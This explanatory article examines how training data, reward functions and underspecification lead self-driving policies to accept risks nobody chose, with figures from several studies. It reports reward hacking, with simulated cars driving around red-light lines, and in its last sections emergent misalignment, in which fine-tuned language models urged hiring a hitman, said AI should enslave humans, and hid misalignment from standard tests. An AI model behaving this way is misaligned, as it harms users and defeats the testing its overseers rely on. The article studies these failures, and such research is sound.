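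The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found a disparity between lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a large American dataset, that neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained. King's College London's news item on the study of eight detectors, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, gives a gap of just over 7.5 per cent in favour of lighter skin. That widely reported figure is out of date. A later version of the study puts the average miss rate at 30.2 per cent for lighter skin and 29.7 per cent for darker skin, a difference that isn't statistically significant. All four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The gap between children and adults, however,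 appears in every detector. At night, the detectors also missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men, although the daytime rates were almost identical.

It is unclear whether newer detectors have narrowed the gap for children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector, with five older pedestrian detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities, but it studied posture and obstruction, not age or skin tone. The detectors did worse on people seen from the side, as people crossing in front of a car usually are, and on people standing with their legs together. The older Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest bias, so newer detectors aren't necessarily fairer.

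### Unequal risk from equal weights

If a car fails to detect one group of pedestrians more often than another, that group can be at greater risk even if the car's cost function treats everyone the same. The invented formula for the woman at the kerb gave a penalty of 200 points for hitting a pedestrian, and a 2 per cent chance that she would step out was enough to make the car slow. Suppose the person at the kerb is either an adult or a child, with the same chance of stepping out. The car slows if it detects the person, but otherwise holding its speed appears to carry no penalty, so it doesn't slow.

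At the average miss rates above, a car judging from a single image would slow for 76 out of 100 adults but only 56 out of 100 children. An engineer who checked the formula wouldn't find this difference, because it assigns the same 200 points to both. An end-to-end model doesn't list pedestrians, but it would also fail to slow for a child if the child's pixels had too little effect on the braking command.

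A moving car takes many images, so it has more than one chance to detect a person. If each image gave an independent chance of detection, the probability of missing someone five times in a row would be about 0.08 per cent for an adult and 1.6 per cent for a child. Both are much lower than the single-image rates, but the child's is now about 20 times the adult's. The chances aren't independent, though, since a small figure in poor light stays hard to see from one image to the next. Lidar and radar may also detect people that a camera misses, so single-image miss rates are a poor guide to how often a complete car would hit someone. But even when the car does detect a person, a delay can be dangerous, since an extra half-second at 30 miles an hour leaves it nearly 7 metres less in which to stop.

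### Filtering, synthetic hazards and safety scores

Few developers would train a car only on raw recordings. They can also filter out bad driving, add simulated hazards and fine-tune the network on a safety score. Waymo, for example, trains on improved versions of drives that its evaluator has flagged. So a finished car won't necessarily have the flaws that plain imitation produces.

Engineers can filter out habits they know how to recognise. They could delete every clip in which a driver failed to yield, but that would discard about 60 per cent of the encounters in the Minnesota data, including every encounter at two junctions. The network would then learn mostly from places where drivers tend to stop, and might drive differently elsewhere. Filtering is also less likely to catch a driver who passes a row of parked vans at a legal but risky speed, because nothing in the clip looks wrong.

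Adding hazards to the training data makes rare errors count for more. If engineers increased the number of close calls a hundredfold, to about 1 clip in 200, network A's average loss would rise to about 1.5 and training would favour network B. The multiplier would then partly determine how much ordinary driving quality the car gives up to handle close calls with pedestrians better, even if the engineers thought of it as a detail of the dataset. Simulated close calls help only if the pedestrians in them look and move enough like real ones.

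The clearest results here concern safety scores. DriveDPO, the method of Shang and colleagues, starts with 8,192 candidate paths derived from human driving. A simulator gives each path a safety score, using the formula that combines collisions, drivable ground, progress, time to collision and comfort. The network then learns to give each path a probability proportional to

(similarity to the human path)^0.1 × (safety score)^1.0

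Because the two terms are multiplied, a path with a safety score of zero gets a target probability of zero, however human-like it is.

The second stage adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique for fine-tuning language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The computer samples 1,024 paths from the network and picks the one that scores best on the combined measure. It pairs this with a path that lies close to the human driver's but has a safety score below 0.3. Training raises the probability of the better path relative to the other. This trains the network on the cases that plain imitation handles worst, where a path looks human but is unsafe.

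Shang and colleagues compared the stages on about 12,000 test scenes. Higher is better in every column.

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Drivable ground | Progress | Time to collision | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Safety score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

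Compared with using human paths alone, the full method reduced the shortfall on collisions from 2.4 points to 1.5. The car also stayed on drivable ground more reliably and made more progress, so on this test the extra safety didn't come from driving timidly.

The test favours the method, though, because the network was trained on the same formula used to score it. The other road users also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. In a separate closed-loop test, DriveDPO completed 30.6 per cent of routes successfully, compared with 30.0 per cent for the best of the older methods. Neither set of results separates collisions with pedestrians from other collisions. The average could therefore improve because the policy avoids other cars better, even if it treats people at crosswalks exactly as before.

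The results also suggest that human data is not the source of all the risk. The network trained only on the safety score had the worst results for collisions and time to collision, and Shang and colleagues describe its behaviour as aggressive. Human examples evidently taught the other networks some caution that the safety score left out. Researchers also use human data to stabilise self-play. Yet the network without human examples had a higher total score than the one trained only to imitate humans, 87.2 against 82.5, because it made more progress and stayed on drivable ground more often. A developer who chose between those two by total score would pick the one whose collision score fell almost twice as far short of perfect.

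## How can a reward function teach a car to take risks nobody chose?

A car trained purely by reinforcement learning can learn to take risks even though it has no human driver's bad habits to copy. The sizes of the rewards and penalties in its reward function determine how much extra danger is worth a shorter trip. Designers often pick those sizes to make training work, without calculating the trade-off they imply.

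### The crash rate a reward function accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, showed how to calculate part of it. Their paper, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2023, compares a trip on which the car arrives, a trip on which it crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Nobody would set off towards a certain crash, but most people accept a small chance of one in order to get somewhere. The *indifference point* is the crash rate at which the reward function scores driving and staying parked as equally good. If p is the probability of arriving and G is the total reward, it lies where

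G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Knox and colleagues then convert p into a distance:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a full trip

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip the car covers before crashing.

Suppose a designer gives a car +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked score the same on average when p − 10 × (1 − p) = 0. That makes p 10/11, or 10 completed trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, the car collides once every 10.5 trip lengths, or every 105 km if a trip is 10 km long. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than staying parked. With +1 and −1, the threshold drops to 1.5 trip lengths, or 15 km. To require 500,000 km between collisions on trips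 of this length, the designer would have to make the crash penalty about 50,000 times the reward for arriving.

The researchers reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could apply the test to nine reward functions. Seven gave a higher total to the trip that ended in a crash than to staying parked. This can happen when a car earns reward along the way. For example, if a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for crashing, it finishes with 5 − 3 = 2 points when it crashes halfway through a 10 km trip, while a parked car has 0.

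Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still score as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate roughly, by multiplying the usual rate for that age group by 37, but even a large error in that estimate would still let the policy crash far more often than the teenager. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

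These figures are the crash rates that the scores allow, and the trained cars may crash less often. A policy trained with +1 and −1 won't normally crash every 1.5 trips, because each crash it avoids still raises its score. If the car could avoid a crash without losing any other reward, a penalty of 0.001 would in principle be enough to teach it to do so. The size of the penalty matters when avoiding a crash lowers another part of the score, for example by taking more time. A car passing a row of parked vans faces this trade-off, because slowing down always delays it but very rarely prevents an injury.

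A designer can't just set a very large penalty for crashing, though, because the car crashes constantly early in training and would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. With either method, someone still has to decide what the full penalty should be.

### Hints and hand-tuning

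Designers also reward behaviour that they expect to lead to good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers. Examples include rewards for staying near the middle of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Such hints speed up learning, but they can conflict with safety. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some forms of shaping are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues examined eight shaped reward functions most closely and found no discussion of such a guarantee for any of them.

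The weights mostly came from trial and error. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the formula by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. This is a reasonable way to catch a car that drives in circles to collect progress points, but a poor way to catch one that passes parked vans slightly too fast. Tuning also fits the reward to the situations the designer happened to test, and its effects in other situations are unknown.

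### What a bare reward produced

Cornelisse and colleagues tested what a car learns from a reward that gives no hints about how to drive. They used the reward described earlier, with +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, so its indifference point is 1.5 trips per collision. They trained policies by self-play for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 63 years of driving. Some policies trained on this reward alone. For others, they added a penalty for departing from the choices of an "anchor", a small network that imitated between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving.

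The researchers then tested each policy on 10,000 recorded street scenes that it hadn't trained on, with the policy driving one car in each scene. The other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car, so the table lists the collisions the car caused separately from its total.

| Human driving in the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
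|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Without human data, the car caused a collision about once in 48 drives. That is far better than one in 1.5 trips, which confirms that a policy can be much safer than its reward function requires, but it is three times the rate of the car anchored to half an hour of human driving. The network trained on those 30 minutes completed only 37 per cent of the same kind of test cleanly when it drove by itself. Anchoring the policy to it still reduced some of the policy's more dangerous behaviour, and Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how.

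A developer who looked only at the last column could easily miss the improvement. The share of clean arrivals barely changed, from 96.7 per cent without human data to 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it, because the anchored car hit fewer things but left the road more than twice as often. The reward function penalises both failures equally. On a real street, a car that leaves the road might hit people standing behind the kerb or just drive onto grass.

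Collision rates also depend on other drivers' habits. The policy trained without human data had a collision in 1.0 per cent of runs when copies of itself drove the other cars. Its rate was higher among recorded humans, partly because a recording can't brake, but probably also because the humans didn't share the conventions that the policy and its copies had learned. In the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault collision rate rose to 4.9 per cent for this policy and to between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent for policies anchored to human data.

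### Why discounting makes a car hurry

This reward function has no term for speed, but the policy without human data finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the anchored one. The drives are short because each recorded scene lasts only 9 seconds. The policy without human data often followed roughly the human's route but got well ahead of where the human had been, and the researchers' videos show it driving very fast and swerving around other cars.

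Cornelisse and colleagues trace the haste to *discounting*. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step the policy has to wait for it, which makes learning more stable. They used 0.99 per tenth of a second, so the reward for arriving shrinks as the trip gets longer:

Arriving after 3.8 seconds: 0.99^38 ≈ 0.68

Arriving after 6.4 seconds: 0.99^64 ≈ 0.53

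Saving 2.6 seconds therefore raises the reward by about 30 per cent. How much danger would that justify? Suppose the slow trip is perfectly safe and the fast one has a probability q of a crash halfway, where the penalty of 1 has shrunk to about 0.83. The two trips score the same when

(1 − q) × 0.68 − q × 0.83 = 0.53

which gives a q of about 10 per cent. Under this training setup, a car would be right to accept a 1 in 10 chance of crashing in order to arrive 2.6 seconds sooner. That is 25 seconds of travel time per crash, whereas the invented policy that hurried past parked vans saved 19 years for each serious injury.

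The trained policy didn't go that far. Compared with the anchored version, it saved 2.6 seconds per drive and caused about 1.5 more collisions per 100 drives, which implies a trade-off of roughly three minutes saved per extra collision. This is only an indication, because the two policies differ in more than speed and many of the collisions were minor. But nobody on the research team set out to choose this trade-off. It depends on the discount of 0.99, which is listed with the learning rate in a table of training settings, so a reviewer who read only the reward function would not see any value placed on time.

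Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point to a related cause in *SPACeR*. In earlier self-play systems, a car earned its reward only at the destination and then vanished from the simulation, which encouraged unnatural acceleration. They trained their own policies to stay close to a large model of human driving, and found that they could then drop the destination reward without losing performance. In their main experiments, however, simulated pedestrians followed recorded paths and couldn't react to a car that was going too fast.

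### Pedestrians disappear from the severity figures

Human data also appeared to make the remaining collisions much milder. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, 23.3 per cent of at-fault collisions exceeded 15 miles an hour without an anchor, compared with 2.0 per cent with one. The paper counts 213 collisions without an anchor and 62 with one. Neither percentage matches a whole number of crashes out of those totals, so the percentages may be based on only some of the collisions, but either way the 2.0 per cent is about one crash.

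The 15 miles an hour is not the speed of the car. It is the sudden change in the car's own velocity at impact, which researchers use to estimate how badly the people inside a vehicle will be hurt:

change in velocity = other party's mass / (car's mass + other party's mass) × 1.1 × closing speed

If a 1,500 kg car runs into a stationary car of the same mass at 30 miles an hour, its velocity changes by 16.5 miles an hour, which puts the crash in the severe group. If it hits a pedestrian at the same speed, the formula uses a pedestrian mass of 75 kg, and the car's velocity changes by only 1.6 miles an hour. The car would have to hit a standing pedestrian at nearly 290 miles an hour for the collision to count as severe.

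The measure is a sensible proxy for injuries to occupants, but it can't show whether human data made collisions with pedestrians less harmful. The paper also doesn't report pedestrian collisions separately. Its results show that the anchored policy causes fewer collisions overall and fewer violent ones between vehicles, but they would look much the same whether the policy had become better or worse at avoiding pedestrians.

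### Red lights, stop signs and crosswalks

More detailed reward functions also have gaps. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real one. The cars earned points for reaching waypoints, keeping to the lane and staying in motion. They lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light. Most of these rewards and penalties varied in size from car to car, so training included both careful and careless drivers. The researchers set the penalties to their maximum for the tests, so the failures they found came from a car at the careful end of the range.

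In the simulator used by Sisask and colleagues, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and crossed the junction on red without losing a point. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, though Knox and colleagues object that the term implies the policy is at fault, when it has correctly maximised a flawed formula. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16 per cent to cars driving around the line. In the other 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which counted as a violation in the test but not in training.

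Stop signs had no reward attached to them because the map recorded stop signs and give-way signs as the same thing, and the researchers didn't want the car to halt at every give-way sign. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, there was no other vehicle the car had to deal with. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The car had learned to give way in most of the cases where it needed to, because it had learned to avoid collisions, but it had learned nothing about the sign itself.

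In a further test, the researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car facing a stop line on a side road, with the same policy driving both. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter. Two copies of the policy can avoid colliding by following any shared convention about who goes first, but a human driver on the main road will expect the other car to stop. Sisask and colleagues list too much reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons for their policies' poor test scores.

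The results for pedestrians are more direct than anything in the other self-play papers. The reward included nothing for giving way to pedestrians. The car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, close to the 40 per cent rate for human drivers in the Minnesota study. The policy had never seen a human drive, so a low yielding rate doesn't have to come from human data. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14 per cent of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent, and drove across in front in 15 per cent, or about 10 scenes.

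The car would not have lost reward for how it treated the pedestrian in any of those 10 passes. A pedestrian who sees a car cutting across her path may stop, jump back or stumble, but these pedestrians kept walking along fixed paths whatever the car did, so the policy could not learn that its behaviour affects theirs. The researchers propose a penalty for driving past people who are waiting to cross. This would probably raise the 39 per cent, but somebody would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

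Because the penalties varied during training, Sisask and colleagues could also measure their effects. Collision penalties ranged from 0 to 1. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions between cars, though only about 19 per cent of pairs would contain such a car if the values were paired at random. One car with a low penalty was enough to make a collision more likely, and the other car's penalty made little difference. Raising the penalty for leaving the road above 0.25 had no further effect. So changing a weight can have a large effect in one part of its range and almost none in another, and the reward formula doesn't show where that shift will occur.

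### Nine terms or half an hour of driving

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) had more computing power and got much better results from a similar approach. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, they trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in a system called GIGAFLOW, without human examples. On one standard set of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 93, compared with 29 for the policy from the simulated crosswalk tests. The GIGAFLOW policy also ran almost no red lights. This puzzled Sisask and colleagues, who believed they had modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way. Their network was about a tenth of the size and was trained on a different map, but they don't identify what caused the difference.

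Cornelisse and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms and several kinds of random variation in training. They present their own method, which uses half an hour of recorded human driving, as an easier way to get sensible behaviour. In GIGAFLOW, the trade-off is in the reward weights, and an engineer can read and question each one, even if their combined effect is hard to work out. In the other method, it is in the human data, which supplies caution that no one has to write down but also passes on whatever the recorded drivers do at crosswalks.

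GIGAFLOW's best-known result is more than 3 million km between incidents. That figure comes from self-play, in which the car shares the road with copies of itself, so it doesn't measure how often the car would hit human drivers or pedestrians.

### An average can hide a rare disaster

Even a reward function with sensible weights can lead to risky choices if the car compares plans by their average score. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that generate many possible paths and pick one. Two paths can have similar average scores even though one would occasionally end in disaster.

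Suppose the car predicts ten equally likely futures and gives each a score (the numbers here are invented). If it keeps its speed past a parked van, nine futures score 95 and the tenth, where somebody steps out, scores 20. If it slows down, all ten score 86.

Average at full speed = (9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5

Average when slowing = 86

A car that maximises the average keeps its speed. Zhao and colleagues also look at the worst fifth of the outcomes, a measure that financial risk managers call conditional value at risk. For the faster plan, the two worst outcomes average (20 + 95) / 2 = 57.5. Their method subtracts half the gap between the overall average and this figure, so the faster plan's score falls to 87.5 − 15 = 72.5. The slower plan has no gap, keeps its 86 and wins. (The method makes a further, smaller deduction for plans whose scores vary a lot between futures.)

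The researchers added this to an existing driving network and left the part that proposes paths unchanged. On a simulated benchmark that uses the same scoring formula as DriveDPO's tests, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5, more than halving the shortfall from 100. The score for progress fell slightly, from 89.1 to 88.7. But most of the safety gain came from predicting several futures in more detail. Switching to the risk-sensitive ranking at the end raised the collision score by only 0.2 points.

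The method is also less suited to the rarest dangers than its name suggests. A child might run out from behind a van once in every 100,000 times the car passes one. The network generates four futures for each plan and summarises the outcomes with ten numbers, so it could easily miss her. Even if it included her at the right probability, she would barely affect the ranking unless the score for hitting a child was extremely low. Looking only at the worst fifth of outcomes makes each of them count five times as much, and averaging that equally with the ordinary score reduces the factor to three. Designers who change how the car combines its scores therefore still have to decide how bad hitting a child is.

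### From the simulator to the road

All of this evidence comes from research systems that no company would probably put on a street. The self-play policies from Cornelisse's and Sisask's teams have around 600,000 weights each, tiny by current standards, and they receive the exact positions of nearby road users instead of camera images. Sisask and colleagues say that their policies' collision rates are too high for real traffic. A commercial robotaxi also learns from a great deal of human driving, and engineers would probably notice quickly if it drove around red lights through the oncoming lane.

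The same arithmetic applies to any company that trains with a score that adds up progress and collisions. The score determines how much progress offsets a collision, and if it discounts later rewards, delay makes those rewards worth less. Waymo uses reinforcement learning, and PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving software for trucks, reports using self-play for its SuperDrive system. The companies could calculate the indifference points for their own vehicles in minutes, but an outsider can't, because none of their public descriptions covered here gives the weights or the discount.

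Deployed systems also have protection that the research policies lacked. SuperDrive's planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer checks that they avoid collisions and meet other basic constraints before the truck follows one. Such a layer should stop many of the crude failures in the Tartu simulations. It is less likely to correct haste, because a truck passing parked vans at the speed limit isn't on course to hit anything its sensors can see. The layer can also choose only from the paths the planner proposes, and a planner that has learned to hurry may not propose the slower path a careful driver would take.

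## Why can designers not predict what a system has learned?

A developer could correct every reward weight, remove every careless driver from the recordings, and still not know how the trained car will behave on an unfamiliar street. Training and testing check a policy only in the situations they include. Many policies can behave well in all those situations, and the developer can't tell from the scores which one training produced.

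### A wrong objective or a wrong lesson

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, distinguish two failures. One is *goal misspecification*, in which the objective itself is wrong, so a policy can score well and still behave badly. Reward hacking is one form of this. Knox and colleagues found two papers whose reward functions discouraged a car from overlapping the lane for oncoming traffic. On a narrow street, this would also discourage the car from moving out to give a cyclist more room.

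In *goal misgeneralisation*, a program trained on the right objective learns the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a computer game in which a program earns a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin is reliably near the end of the level, so the program learns to go to the end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the program still goes to the end.

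A car could make the same mistake. Suppose its reward function correctly penalises every collision with a pedestrian, but the simulated pedestrians cross only at painted crosswalks. The car can earn the full reward by slowing down wherever it detects the paint. A car that learned to do this would brake for empty crosswalks on a real street and keep its speed when somebody crossed between parked cars.

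A designer can tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the training formula. The car that crowds the cyclist scores well, so the formula needs to change. The car that hits someone between the crosswalks scores badly, so the formula was right and the training situations need to change. A car can have both problems.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, because the usual remedies for incompetence can make a wrong goal more harmful. Better predictions would help a car that misjudges its braking distance the first time it drives in snow. But if a car has learned that any gap is acceptable as long as nobody gets hit, more accurate predictions of where a pedestrian will walk would let it pass her more closely.

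### Fifty networks with the same score

Policies trained on the same data can learn different behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

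In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a network that names the object in a photograph. The copies had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, and how often two copies gave different answers.

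| | Ordinary photographs | Heavily pixelated photographs | Objects in unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| ResNet-50, pairs disagree | 16% | not given | 51% |
| BiT, accuracy | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| BiT, pairs disagree | 6% | not given | 25% |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on the ordinary test. On pixelated photographs, they all did much worse, and their scores varied more than 20 times as much. A copy's ordinary score gave little or no indication of how well it would do on the pixelated photographs.

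The last column is more relevant to a car. The copies had almost the same average accuracy on objects in unusual settings, yet two copies disagreed on half the images. Part of the disagreement arises because the networks were usually wrong, and many different wrong answers were possible. Two copies disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

Scale helped but didn't remove the problem. BiT was more accurate than the smaller network and its copies agreed more often, but on low-contrast photographs the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 1.9 points for BiT and 0.8 for the smaller network.

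D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies differed only in the random starting point of their final training. Two copies that they compared closely gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but differed in reliability for a fifth type. A hospital with the fifth type would have to test its copy to find out how it behaved.

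### Two policies at a hidden crosswalk

A small invented example shows how this could happen in driving. Suppose a policy chooses its speed at a crosswalk, in km/h, with this formula:

speed = 30 − 15 × [w × hidden + (1 − w) × bus]

"Hidden" is 1 if something blocks the car's view of the crosswalk and 0 otherwise. "Bus" is 1 if a bus is standing beside the crosswalk and 0 otherwise. Training sets w to a number between 0 and 1.

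In the company's recordings, only buses block the view, and a bus beside a crosswalk always blocks it. "Hidden" and "bus" therefore have the same value in every recorded scene, so w does not affect the speed in any of them.

| Scene | Times recorded | Speed if w = 1 | Speed if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear crosswalk | 9,000 | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Crosswalk hidden by a bus | 1,000 | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |
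| Crosswalk hidden by a removal van | 0 | 15 km/h | 30 km/h |

The policy with w = 1 slows down because its view is blocked, while the policy with w = 0 slows down for buses. Both match the human drivers equally well in all 10,000 scenes, and a closed-loop test that starts from those scenes can't distinguish them unless it adds something the scenes lack.

Suppose a child steps out from behind a removal van, 6 metres ahead of the car. With the braking figures used earlier (half a second to respond, then slowing by 8 metres per second every second), the car stops after about 3.2 metres under the policy with w = 1, but hits the child at about 23 km/h under the policy with w = 0.

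The random starting weights could determine which policy the company gets. D'Amour and colleagues show the same effect in a simple model of an epidemic. Early case counts determine only the difference between the rate at which people infect others and the rate at which they recover. Models with different values for the two rates can fit those counts equally well and then predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

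Real recordings would include some removal vans, but a few might not be enough to rule out w = 0, because rare scenes, like the close calls in Minnesota, barely affect the average error.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained one driving policy without human data and another anchored to 10 minutes of it. The two policies had the same collision rate when driving among copies of themselves, but different rates among recorded human drivers. A developer who tested them only among copies would have rated them equally safe from collisions. Because the two policies were trained differently, this comparison is less clean than the one between image networks.

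### New streets, new software and new habits

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. A car might move to a city with trams, or encounter a kind of scooter that didn't exist when its training data was recorded. More data makes such surprises less common, but much of it adds little. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving collected by Waymo and noted that uninteresting behaviour, such as driving straight, dominated the data.

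Distribution shift made every copy of ResNet-50 perform worse on pixelated images, and a developer could have discovered this by testing one copy. Because of underspecification, though, the copies differed in how badly they did, so that test wouldn't have shown how another copy would perform.

A company faces the same difficulty each time it retrains its driving software. Published evidence from commercial cars is scarce, but the BiT experiment is a reasonable parallel because all 30 copies of the model started from the same pretrained weights, much as a new version of driving software may build on an old one. Two copies with nearly identical accuracy disagreed on 6 per cent of ordinary photographs and 25 per cent of unusual ones.

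Suppose the old version of a car's software handles 990 out of 1,000 crosswalk scenes correctly and the new version handles 992. The update may have fixed two failures and changed nothing else, or it may have fixed all ten old failures and introduced eight new ones at crosswalks where the car used to stop. Engineers who replay the scene they meant to fix, as Tesla did with the dog walker, will see the improvement. To find the eight new failures, they would have to compare the two versions scene by scene.

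People can also change the situations a car encounters by adapting to it. If robotaxis stop for anyone near the kerb, pedestrians may start stepping out in front of them sooner than they would in front of a human driver. If the share of pedestrians who step out with less than two seconds to spare rose from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 as the cars became familiar, a car would face five times as many of these emergencies, even though its learned weights hadn't changed.

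A simulator can miss this even if its simulated road users react to the car. Some of them could do so in the closed-loop tests by Baniodeh and colleagues, but the study's data came only from miles driven by people, so it contained no examples of how pedestrians behave around a car that drives itself.

### A result that surprised its discoverers

A well-known failure to foresee what a network would learn comes from language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw, with no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

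It also changed in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the extra training. For example, it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

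Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. The answers in the two insecure datasets were the same, so a designer who inspected only the answers couldn't have told which dataset would produce a broadly misaligned model. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code.

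Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the team had run "a little survey" asking people to predict the result, without revealing that it was surprising. Respondents hadn't expected it, he said, and he knew of no theory that had predicted it. A small, informal survey can't establish what proportion of experts would have been wrong, but it does record what people thought before they knew the result. Betley's *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original paper, lists how to predict the effect among its open questions.

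Later studies have reproduced the effect and found that it depends heavily on details. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. The study also trained models from four families, using two random seeds for each model, and counts the effect as inconsistent if it is significant with only one seed.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Much of this apparent correction came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could again push the models into and out of misalignment.

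*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows most directly that a standard test can miss misaligned behaviour. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless, helpful answers. The model appeared aligned on the standard test at every proportion they tried. When they added instructions about coding, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code.

### How much of this applies to cars?

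Some of the headline figures may overstate the effect. A commenter on the forum post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that an open model, Qwen-2.5, gave only about 4 to 6 per cent misaligned answers, and argues that the much higher rates depended on selected questions or on tests that resembled the training data.

The effect may also be more predictable than it first seemed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that measurements of a model's internal activity before the extra training could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. The researchers also tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but was better aligned overall, which suggests the outcome isn't arbitrary. But they were predicting the details of an effect that researchers already knew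 to look for.

Cars differ from language models in ways that probably matter. A language model learns from the writing of all sorts of people, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites studies that trace emergent misalignment to internal features representing a persona, or character. Changing the persona can change the answers to thousands of unrelated questions. A network that produces only steering and acceleration has no obvious equivalent of a persona, although Waymo's system includes a language model for rare scenes. The findings on language models therefore don't justify concluding that a car trained on rude merging would start driving at pedestrians.

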